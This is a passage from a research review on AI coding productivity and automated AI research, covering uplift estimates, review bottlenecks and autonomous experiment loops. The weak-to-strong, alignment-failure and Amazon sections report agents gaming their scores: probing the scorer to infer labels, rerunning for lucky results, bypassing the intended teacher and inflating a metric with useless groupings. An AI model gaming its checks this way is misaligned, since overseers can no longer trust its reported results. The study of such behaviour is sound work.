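Statistics that group tasks into broad categories can miss this shift. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) estimate that Claude's chat service raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. They found that people regularly use Claude in categories covering about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and that it saves 80% of the time on the tasks in Claude's transcripts. METR suspects that the estimate is too high, because within each category people probably bring Claude the tasks that it speeds up most.

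### METR's transcripts

In a study for METR, Amy Deng tested whether records of coding sessions could replace expensive trials. Deng analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from January 2026, produced by seven of METR's technical staff. She had GPT-5 estimate, from a compressed version of each transcript, how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts without AI. Deng divided this estimate by the time the person had spent, counting every ten-minute period in which they typed at least one message to an agent. Each period counted only once, even if they were using several agents.

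The resulting savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, allowing for daily variation. The table gives the central estimate for each person. Main agents are those a person instructs directly, excluding helpers that the agents start.

| Staff member | Main agents at once | Time saving | Hours a day with Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.32 | 11.6 times | 11.3 |
| B | 1.52 | 6.3 times | 4.1 |
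| C | 1.40 | 5.1 times | 3.9 |
| D | 1.17 | 3.9 times | 2.0 |
| E | 1.19 | 3.3 times | 3.0 |
| F | 1.26 | 3.2 times | 3.2 |
| G | 1.05 | 2.1 times | 1.3 |

Person A often writes detailed plans with instructions for checking the work, which sometimes lets an agent run for one to three hours or more while he starts other agents. In his most extreme session, he sent two messages and the agent compared 23 software tools against a specification. GPT-5 estimated that this would have taken a person 13 hours, 196 times as long as Person A spent.

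Deng believes running several agents can substantially increase the time saved, but the table isn't enough to establish this. Person A also used Claude Code for far more hours than anyone else, and may have had more work that suited it. Some of his extra agents may have achieved nothing, because he sometimes ran them in loops that continued after the real work was finished.

Deng treats all these figures as soft upper bounds on uplift, partly because of errors in GPT-5's estimates. Deng compared them with 34 human estimates, 26 of which came from people judging their own sessions. GPT-5's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three, but most were too high. GPT-5 tended to count a session as successful if the person left without complaining, and it could miss work that was undone in a later session. Its estimates were also based on a general software engineer, while the staff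 mostly did work they specialised in and would have finished sooner.

Task substitution is another reason. One person judged that they would not have done 3.5 of their eight pull requests without AI, and these made up about 47% of the estimated time. If that work had no value, a fourfold saving would shrink to about 2.1-fold (4 × 0.53). Like the researcher with the uplift of 2.5, the staff also spent part of the day on other things.

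Deng's measure of human time could make long runs in particular look better than they are. It records no time for someone who reads an agent's report for half an hour without typing. But it counts a one-line message as ten minutes, which overstates the time spent on both short exchanges and quick instructions.

Epoch AI applied a similar method to 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It had three AI models estimate how long an engineer without AI would need to write each merged pull request, then added up the hours for each contributor on each day. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of those days contained more than 24 hours of estimated work, compared with 2% a year earlier. The 2% figure is uncertain because it represents only two days out of 101, but the share was also only about 1% in the second half of 2025.

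Epoch's results are more modest than METR's highest. Producing 24 hours' worth of code in an eight-hour day would be a threefold speed-up, whereas multiplying person A's saving by his hours gives roughly 130 hours of estimated work on an average day. His transcripts include exploration and code that he never merged, while Epoch counted only merged changes to one project. The difference may mean that much of the time agents save goes into work that is never merged, that GPT-5's estimates were too high, or both.

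Epoch had no record of how long its contributors worked, and it could not use METR's validation because it gave its models the finished code instead of transcripts. On a typical pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch also treats its result as an upper bound, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

### What happened to review when output doubled

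He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a business software company whose chief technology officer set a public target in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues consider its results closer to an upper bound than an industry average.

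He and colleagues studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. That ratio includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company, so the researchers compared developers before and after they began using AI, relative to other developers in the same months. Their main estimate is that by April 2026 AI had raised output to 1.46 times what it would otherwise have been. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, put the average effect of adoption at 14% and 18%, and neither result is clearly different from zero.

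Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose faster than the total. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. But He and colleagues could not tell how much the extra code was worth.

Reviewers could not keep up because the company's total pull requests rose 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times.

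| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

If these shares refer to the same months as the totals, about nine times as many pull requests as before had no human review (3.1 × 32/11). Among those that people did comment on, the slowest tenth took more than 73 hours from first commit to completion in 2026, compared with about 63 before the increase.

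Developers did not reverse a larger share of merged changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden fall in quality. These two measures reveal little about security flaws or code that will be hard to change in two years.

The data don't separate interactive use from autonomous runs, so the 1.46 figure covers both. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories (separate stores of code) created since 2022. In older repositories the estimated increase was only 12%, which could be due to chance. The small gain in older code is consistent with the slowdown in METR's first trial.

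### From code to released software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, measures both commits and later stages of software development. As noted in the earlier comparison of assistants and agents, autonomous agents added about 17% to commits for people who already had interactive agents. With all the tools together, developers made 2.8 times as many commits and opened 2.5 times as many pull requests, but worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and produced 1.3 times as many releases.

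With code completion and interactive agents, commits rose by 140% but releases by only 30% (10% from code completion and 20% from interactive agents). The popular summary of these results, 180% more coding but 30% more releases, includes autonomous agents in the first figure but not the second.

The number of releases isn't a perfect measure of value either, because a team that publishes a new version every month could double the improvements in each one without changing the count. But app store data also show little sign of a large gain for users. New apps became more common in three of the four stores studied, yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them.

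Demirer and colleagues explain the falling gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with more work, such as review. If output at one stage rises by a factor A and the work at the next stage stays the same, output there rises by

G = [θ·A^ρ + 1 − θ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ measures how strongly the next stage depends on what it receives. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. The estimated σ is 0.25, so extra code is a poor replacement for human effort.

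If θ were 0.5, an invented value, doubling the amount of code would raise output at the next stage by 21%, and even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%. The 17% increase in commits from autonomous agents would shrink to about 7%. On these assumptions, a team limited to interactive AI would lose much less finished work than its commit count suggests.

That calculation makes two pessimistic assumptions about autonomous runs: that people don't move any of their time from writing to reviewing, and that agents only make commits. Agents can also open pull requests, and a gain at that later stage has fewer stages left in which to shrink.

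### Would maintainers accept the agents' code?

How much review an agent's work needs depends partly on how far people can trust automatic tests. METR (2026) studied this using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. Agents try to fix each problem, and a program tests the result. METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written fixes without telling them who or what had written each one.

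The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' fixes that passed the tests, after METR adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency. METR had also given them human-written fixes that the projects had merged, and they accepted only 68% of those. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 68%, so a model with a raw rate of 34% would score 50%.

Some of the rejected code was merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Other rejected code passed the tests but broke something else or failed to solve the problem. The changes were also small. Human-written fixes in the sample changed about 17 lines on average, far fewer than an agent might produce in a day-long run.

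A researcher who relied on the tests here would have accepted many fixes that the maintainers would not. The tests seemed to offer the quick review that makes a long unattended run worthwhile, but reading the code as well would take longer and make such a run less attractive.

METR leaves open whether the agents could have done better work. Each had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor can usually revise a rejected change. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the style problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current agents might do better. The lack of feedback is useful for comparing interactive and autonomous work, because an agent running unattended gets no feedback either. The study did not test how many of the rejected fixes would have been accepted after one round of comments.

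### Will review remain the limit?

Demirer expects the pressure on people to ease. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports Demirer's view that today's bottlenecks reflect ways of working that predate AI. Companies could, for example, form smaller teams and move people to the later stages of production. Output from better models should also need less correction. In METR's study, the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mainly in code quality.

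*Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (Li, Ye and Olowoniyi, 2026) offers some support from two fast-growing open-source projects, vLLM and SGLang, which are both programs for running language models. The number of pull requests merged each month rose about twentyfold, yet half of them were still merged within about a day of being opened. The slowest tenth took at least two weeks. But both projects also attracted many more contributors, some of whom may have helped with reviews, and the times exclude pull requests that were never merged. Reviewers may also have merged some changes quickly because they checked them only briefly.

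He and colleagues are less hopeful. They argue that human attention becomes the bottleneck once AI makes code easy to write. Longer AI runs could make the shortage of attention worse, because each hour people spend instructing the AI produces more work to review. At their company, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author.

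*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) has evidence from the public code of 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. About 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI had a reviewer other than the person who wrote them. The review rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI, although this gap disappears when the analysis weights results by contributor. The rate fell below 30% for people who ran many agents. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before they had such agents, so their habits or kind of project must explain part of the difference.

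The hopeful view is more convincing for code than for research. Tests and AI reviewers can catch much of the broken code, and developers can reverse a bad change when they notice it. But the company that He and colleagues studied, which is the strongest example of one keeping up, did so largely by having people review a smaller share of the work. Reversal rates stayed flat, which could mean that the skipped review was unnecessary or that nobody has found the faults yet.

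A second AI could check that an experiment's code runs and that the numbers in the report match the logs. But the researcher would still have to judge the conclusion of each additional overnight run.

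## Where have long autonomous runs produced research results?

Most of the successes of long autonomous runs in AI research come from tasks where a program can score every attempt, so the researcher is spared most of that judging. The agent can discard its own failures, which use some computing but none of the researcher's time, and a longer run allows more attempts. Reviewing the result then takes almost no time, and this is the case where the earlier break-even calculation favoured unattended runs.

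### One loop, step by step

*autoresearch* (2026) is a small public program by Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently. It has three main files. One prepares the data and computes the score, and an AI agent must not change it. Another holds a small language model and its training code, which the agent may change freely. The third is a page of instructions in plain English, the only file a person is meant to edit.

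The agent edits the training code, for example to change the learning rate or add a layer, and trains the model for exactly five minutes. The scoring program then measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it restores the previous version and tries something else. This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night. Because every experiment gets the same five minutes, a change that would otherwise help the model does not improve the score if it makes training much slower.

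In March 2026 Karpathy let an agent run such experiments for two days. Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that the agent tried about 700 changes and found 20 that helped. Together, those 20 changes made training a somewhat larger model 11% faster. A run like this could also have tested whether the researcher in the opening example should reorder her training texts.

Only 20 of about 700 experiments, or one in 35, produced an improvement. If a person had spent five minutes approving each experiment, the approvals would have taken 58 hours, longer than the whole search. At the same pace, reviewing only the 20 successful changes would have taken less than two hours.

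Some critics said Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, the automated search for better models that AI companies have used for years. He replied that the older methods were far weaker than an agent that can write any code, learn from its earlier experiments and look things up. Neither side had data comparing the agent working alone with a researcher who chose the experiments and used the same agent to run them.

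The loop also keeps changes that scored well by chance. Suppose an agent tries 150 changes that make no real difference. Their scores will still vary a little, and the best will typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. A longer search finds more real improvements but also more lucky scores, so someone has to test the winner on data that wasn't used to choose it. Karpathy's larger model was a partial test of this kind.

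### Do longer runs keep paying off?

In 2024, people still made better use of extra time than agents did. METR's RE-Bench compared agents with human experts on seven engineering problems from machine learning research, each scored automatically. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. The 32 hours were a total across separate attempts, so the benchmark compared total time budgets, not single long runs.

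Those agents are now two years old. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists the main experiments since then. In one, the company Prime Intellect ran a large automated search for faster ways to train a small language model, based on a public speed contest called the NanoGPT speedrun. The company reports that its agents beat the human baseline. If so, people have lost their advantage on at least one task of the kind RE-Bench measured. PostTrainBench, also from 2026, has agents train small models to answer questions better within a fixed time. The fixed limit helps in comparing agents, but the results don't show how much more the agents would achieve with another day.

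None of these results show how well a person directing the same agents would have done. The human baseline is usually an expert's score or an existing record.

Extra time probably helps less when partial progress doesn't raise the score. Someone training a model can improve the score a little at a time, but an attempt at an unsolved mathematics problem usually either succeeds or fails, and a failed proof may give little idea of what to try next.

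### Weak teachers and strong students

Two experiments by Anthropic's alignment researchers ran for days, and the reports on them cover costs and cheating in unusual detail. In the first, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents study how to train a strong AI model when its only teacher is a weaker one. This problem is a stand-in for a future in which people may have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

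The weak teacher labels examples, such as which of two chatbot answers is better, and gets some of them wrong. The strong student has to learn from these labels without seeing the correct ones. The score is the *performance gap recovered*:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy).

As an invented example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with correct labels, a method that gets the student to 75% scores 0.75.

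Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing findings on a forum. They reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000 in computing and model use.

The comparison favors the agents, which could invent new methods while the two researchers tuned existing ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring any number of times. As Wen and colleagues acknowledge, this let the agents tune their methods to the test, so 0.97 is probably too high. However, tuning to the test is unlikely to explain the whole gap, given how wide it is.

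For the set-up, people chose a problem that a program could score, built three sets of test data and removed patterns that would have let an agent guess the labels. The $18,000 doesn't include that work, and Wen and colleagues don't say how long it took. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, leaves out the set-up when it describes proposing research directions as the only meaningful human role.

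Nine agents that each began with a different, deliberately vague direction improved faster and finished higher than nine that chose their own directions and soon converged on a few similar ideas. Results were much worse when Claude wrote detailed ideas in advance for the agents to carry out, partly because the agents were committed to ideas that early experiments would have ruled out.

Agents also did worse with a fixed workflow than without one. The workflow pushed them into full training runs before they had tested an idea on a small scale. This suggests that dividing a long run into prescribed steps can hurt, but the evidence comes from development work, not a controlled comparison. A person at a checkpoint could also have told the agent to do the small test first.

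The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming data, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming. The researchers tried one of the stronger methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, and the score rose by half a point, which could have been noise. They suspect they used the method badly, but also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked with.

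The agents found several ways to cheat, none of which the researchers had predicted. Some trained a model many times with different random starting points and kept the one that scored highest by chance. Others changed one answer at a time and worked out the correct labels from whether the score rose. On the programming data, they ran the code to see if it worked, bypassing the teacher they were supposed to learn from. When the researchers blocked one trick, the agents found others, and only a very strict limit on submissions suppressed them.

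Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' methods than inventing them would have taken. They expect checking to get harder if agents optimise only for the score and the agents' ideas become more difficult to follow.

### Ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried a similar approach in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026) on ten known faults of AI models, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on a small open model for up to 48 hours. They repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score.

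Each test measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares across three to five tests. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and 10% on a third would score 40%, whereas the ordinary average would be 57%. A single test with no progress reduced the overall score to zero. This scoring favored methods that dealt with the fault itself over those that improved results on only one test of it.

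The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. All ten also improved the results on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, so a full run on one fault cost at most $960, excluding the computers for training. People had again chosen and prepared the tests, reading about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each candidate.

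The human comparison involved 28 researchers, each with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and a paper on one of the faults. They had up to eight hours to write a proposal, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

But the researchers couldn't try out their ideas and revise them, while the agents had about 150 attempts per fault. This put the researchers at a severe disadvantage, because the score drops to zero if any one test fails to improve. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without also damaging the model's general abilities. Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't treat the human and agent scores as directly comparable, and they point out that picking the best of 150 noisy scores inflates the agents' results.

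The headline figures exaggerate the difference further. Anthropic reports in its summary that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers closed 20%. The first figure averages the best method from several runs, whereas the second averages six human proposals, good and bad. According to the same summary, the agents were only 20% ahead of the best human proposal, so that proposal must have closed around two thirds of the gap. Its author might well have caught up by spending two days improving it with an agent.

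Chen, Wen and Kirchner compared 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. This seems to conflict with the earlier experiment, where assigned directions helped. The newer agents ran on a better model and began with a literature survey, which may have given them the directions they needed. In both experiments, people gave directions only at the start.

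The check on general abilities was weak, because a method failed only if the model's score on a general test fell by more than roughly 11 to 13 points. The model's ability to follow precise instructions fell with all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points with five of them. Each drop is small enough to be noise, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop in all ten. An engineer looking at the results might have rejected some of these methods because the model lost too much ability.

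The researchers found less cheating this time. The agents submitted trained models instead of answers, so they couldn't work out the labels, and another copy of Claude read their code before each run. A later search of the records found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of the 39, the agent had just rerun the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its fault. The same AI model did both the research and the checking, so it could have missed some of the cheating.

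In a further test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten faults at once in an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The score came from Petri, a program that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Sonnet 5 was optimising this same score, so the result is weaker evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere.

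The most useful detail for the safety proposal is that each attempt in the main runs began with a fresh agent that read notes from the previous ones, as in *Stateless Language Agents*. A limit on how long each agent could run would therefore have hindered the work very little. Requiring a person to approve every method would have hindered it much more, because the agents produced one about every 19 minutes, day and night. At ten minutes each, reviewing 150 methods would take 25 hours.

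### Twelve weeks at Amazon

Two industrial projects published in September 2026 used the loop outside small, tidy experiments. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks of work on Amazon's book recommendations, with more than 220 experiments on two separate systems.

The first system suggests books that a customer might buy next. Each experiment took 9 to 19 hours on several processors. The score was how often six suggestions included the customer's actual next purchase.

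| Who did the work | Best score |
|---|---|
| Engineers, over four working weeks | 3.79% |
| One agent that could change only settings and model design | 3.73% |
| One agent that could rewrite the training code | 4.17% |
| With a second agent that repaired the code before each run | 5.48% |
| With a third agent that suggested a new direction when progress stalled | 6.90% |

The researchers added the agents one after another, so some of the later gains may have come from more time. The 6.90% is the result on the best of 11 test dates. The average was 6.18%, still 1.63 times the engineers' score.

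During an unrelated experiment, an agent also noticed that the engineers' system left out about 83% of the books because no purchase records linked them to others. Without being asked, it used the books' text to include them. But it couldn't tell when its own approach had stopped producing much improvement. After several experiments with little progress, the third agent told it to look at what information the model received instead of adjusting the model. The score then rose from 5.48% to 5.98% in three experiments.

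Here another AI, which people had designed for the job, did the redirecting. A person could have done it without slowing the work much. When each experiment takes 9 hours or more, someone can read every result before the next one starts, as long as the results arrive during waking hours. Supervising each step slows the work much more when experiments take five minutes, as Karpathy's did.

The second system groups similar books, and its experiments took less than an hour. An agent raised the main score from 0.348 to 0.691 without human help. Between later runs, people changed its data and goals, and the best score reached 0.735. That small gain understates what the people contributed, because they also made the task harder by requiring the groups to match genres. They did so because a high score alone didn't produce useful groups.

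The agent had found that it could raise the score by creating many tiny groups, which are useless to someone browsing for books, and people had to stop it. It never questioned the score. None of the 15 runs met all three of the team's requirements for useful groups, and the researchers concluded that no version of the model would. They then solved the problem by adding a separate step after the model had finished, which the agent had no way to add.

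About a third of its experiments were unproductive. It tried one training length at least six times, despite a written warning that it did not work. In one run, eleven experiments in a row failed before a person noticed that the scoring program was running out of time.

Chandran and colleagues estimate that the agents saved about eight weeks of engineering. They appear to count failed and repeated experiments as labour saved, and they don't report how many hours people spent supervising. They also didn't compare the agents with engineers using AI interactively, who might have avoided many of the failed experiments.

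### Searching for telecom repair records

Min, Uzunalioglu and Trabelsi (2026), in *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems*, report a similar project at Nokia Bell Labs. The task was to find the document that explains how to fix a reported network fault. The agents' best system put a correct document first 34.3% of the time, compared with 38.0% for the company's best human-designed system. The agents' project took ten weeks and the human one about ten months.

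Those figures make the agents look better than they were. The agents started from data, code and tests people had already prepared, and Min and colleagues say the two projects are not a controlled comparison. The agents' system also trailed by more on another measure, placing a correct document among its first ten results 63% of the time, compared with 78% for the human-built system. Still, the winning search cost only $150 to $200 in model use, and its result clearly beat the simpler systems people had built.

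More experiments didn't reliably help. The winning search needed only 17 experiments, and another reached 33.8% with nine, while a team of agents that ran 132 reached only 26.5%. These searches used different models and set-ups, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an agent gains little from extra time if it keeps trying variations of the same idea.

Without guidance, the agents mostly adjusted standard settings, so the researchers had to tell them which other parts of the system to explore. The agents also needed what Min and colleagues call "babysitting", because some stopped early despite instructions never to stop, some repeated old experiments, and one kept explaining how to start a run instead of starting it. The researchers eventually wrote a short script that restarted the agent whenever it stopped.

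The human-designed system did better partly because it combined several models, created extra training data and used a second model to reorder the results. No agent tried any of these, even when its instructions described them. Someone working interactively could have asked for the reordering step, but the study didn't test interactive use, so it doesn't show how much that would have helped.

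## Can AI systems complete open-ended research without help?

The long runs at Anthropic, Amazon and Nokia all relied on a program that scored every attempt. In an open-ended task, the agent must also decide what to try and what would count as an answer. Since 2024, several AI systems have attempted such work from the first idea to the finished paper, and a few of their papers have passed peer review. But experts who closely examined two such projects in 2026 found that the agents had done all the engineering but had not answered the research questions.

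### From an idea to a paper

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, released its first "AI Scientist" in 2024. *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026) describes the system as working in four stages. First, a language model proposes ideas based on a research problem and some starting code. The system then changes the code to test an idea, runs the experiments and adjusts them in response to the results. Next, it analyses the data and produces figures and tables. Finally, it writes a complete paper.

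Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, tested the system with GPT-4o. They asked it for ways to reduce the energy used by recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. They had expected to give it only a prompt, but first had to write a working experiment in a special format, code for the charts and two example ideas.

The system added ten ideas of its own and labelled all twelve as new, although several were well known. It checked for novelty mainly by searching a database of papers for keywords. Five of the twelve experiments never ran because of coding errors. One that did run was supposed to compare four settings but used the same setting every time. It also never reran the standard method it was meant to improve on. Four of the seven finished papers contained wrong or invented numbers.

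Each paper cost about $6 in model use and took about 3.5 hours of human work, most of it spent preparing the starting code. Beel and colleagues estimate that this is 3 to 11 times faster than a person could produce a paper of similar quality. But they compare the papers to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline, so producing them faster adds almost no value.

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes Sakana's second system, which writes its own starting code. The system gets a simple version of the experiment working, tunes the settings, runs the main experiments, and then removes parts of the method to see which ones matter. At each stage, it runs several versions in parallel and tries to fix any that crash. A language model then picks the best version as the starting point for the next stage. This resembles Karpathy's loop, except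 that a language model's judgement replaces the fixed score.

### The papers that passed review

Yamada and colleagues submitted three of the second system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2025. Workshops are smaller meetings with lower standards than the main conference. One paper received an average score of 6.33 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and the other two fell short. The researchers withdrew the successful paper, as they had agreed with the organisers. It tested a change in training meant to help a model combine familiar elements in new ways and reported that the change didn't work, which suited the workshop's focus on negative results.

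Nobody edited the code, the results or the text, but people made several choices between the automated steps. They gave the system the workshop's theme, asked for a second batch of ideas with more practical uses, and picked three of the roughly 40 ideas it produced. The system carried out each project several times, and people chose the best paper for each project. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one criterion was whether the code correctly implemented the idea.

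Yamada and colleagues compare choosing a paper to a professor's decision about which student's work is ready to submit. Choosing a paper is different from writing one, as they say, but a professor's judgement is valuable, and anyone using the system for real research would also have to read its papers to choose among them.

Zochi, a system from the company Intology, passed a harder test when its paper on bypassing the safety rules of language models appeared in the main proceedings of ACL 2025. This leading conference on language processing had accepted about 21% of submissions the year before. According to Intology's *Zochi publishes a paper*, people supplied only the general topic, and Zochi chose the research direction, designed the method and ran the experiments. People made the figures, corrected minor errors, checked all the results and code over several rounds of internal review, and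 wrote the replies to the reviewers. Scientific American also notes that people verified the results and dealt with reviewers. An earlier version had already appeared at a workshop, so the ACL paper did not come from a single uninterrupted run.

### Why is acceptance weak evidence?

Conference decisions are partly a matter of luck. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, had two committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues' summary of the results, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process.

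Reviewers also miss serious faults. Yamada and colleagues examined the accepted paper's code and found that about 57% of the test data also appeared in the training data, which could make the results unreliable. Neither of the two reviews they published mentions this. One reviewer misidentified the part of the model that the method changed, a mistake Yamada and colleagues had expected because the text was unclear. The other reported low confidence in having understood the paper.

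Reviewers can miss even made-up references. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found that more than 100 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, another language processing conference, cited nonexistent work.

An acceptance also means little unless we know how many papers were submitted. Sakana's system submitted three papers and had one accepted, at a workshop that took about 70% of submissions. At that rate, three ordinary papers would average about two acceptances.

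Developers can now generate papers so cheaply that they could hide a very low success rate by submitting many and announcing only the acceptances. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a cost of about $15 per paper for Sakana's first system and describes another system that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who generated 20 for $300 and submitted them all would have an 88% chance of at least one acceptance.

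Sakana reported its two rejections, and Intology says it submitted only one paper, which it considered valuable enough to publish. This rules out repeated submissions to ACL, but doesn't show how many weaker papers Zochi had written before people chose that one. Selection matters for productivity because people also have to read the papers they don't submit. A system that produces one good paper in ten could still be useful, but only if finding the good one takes people less time than writing one themselves.

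AI reviewers could take over some of this reading. Lu and colleagues built one and found that its scores for Sakana's papers rose with newer models and with more computing per paper, which would favour longer runs. But the reviewer is lenient. It would have accepted about half of the 2025 ICLR papers that the conference rejected, whereas the comparable error rate for human reviewers in the NeurIPS experiment was 17%. A high score from it therefore doesn't show that a paper is good, although the trend in its scores may be real.

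Kong and colleagues reviewed developments up to June 2026 and concluded that fully automated systems do not yet consistently meet the standards of major conferences.

### Two unpublished questions

Kirgis and colleagues avoided most of these problems by having people who already knew the subject thoroughly judge the results. They took the central questions from two NeurIPS 2026 submissions that were not yet public. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and one of the paper's authors then reviewed the agent's work as if for the conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a *shadow evaluation*.

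One question, from a paper on "personas", was whether researchers can describe a language model's personality as a set of separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights. The other was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The task was to design an alarm that goes off when new data make the model less accurate, but not when the data change harmlessly.

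The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. Each had six days, $3,000 of model credits, separate credits for experiments and full access to the web. They could start helper agents and send drafts to several AI reviewers. People intervened three times, to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and ask for clearer versions of the papers. They gave no advice about the research.

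| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Model credits spent | just over a third | about 40% |

The agents handled the engineering better than expected, running hundreds of experiments and solving every technical problem except the scaffold bug. In the TabPFN run, for instance, four rented machines kept crashing, and the agent found that a missing folder was the cause. In a survey beforehand, nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a question about this had predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors.

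Both reviewers were also impressed by the literature reviews and noted that the agents' first ideas resembled the reviewers' own early approaches. The Personas agent produced a minor result that its reviewer found interesting. The agent trained a model to write in the style of a misaligned AI, and the model adopted the style without starting to give harmful advice.

Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. The TabPFN agent tested a few possible warning signals, found that none worked well, and concluded that the model's internal workings contained no useful signal. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

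### Five ways the agents failed

From the logs, Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures.

The agents had poor judgement about what makes research publishable. The Personas agent studied five traits that it had apparently picked by hand, such as "formal" and "cheerful", and measured them mainly by counting words typical of each trait. But it had trained the model on text full of such words, so the count could rise even if little else about the model's personality had changed.

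When criticised, the agents rarely found a creative solution. The TabPFN agent took its paper through ten rounds of AI review, and each ended in a weak reject. It mostly responded by adding caveats and claiming less, when it needed a better experiment. The AI reviewers had raised many of the objections that Nguyen later made, but mixed them with minor complaints, and the agent gave both similar weight.

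The agents also failed to backtrack from dead ends. The TabPFN agent had ruled out six approaches within 14 hours and still had more than 100 hours left. It could have started again with a helper agent that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but it spent the rest of the time on a paper arguing that the approach couldn't work.

Poor awareness of time and money made this worse. One agent declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected it again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents trained on human writing misjudge how much they can do in an hour.

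Finally, the agents drifted from their instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review. The Personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration, in line with its instructions, but settled on a method after five hours.

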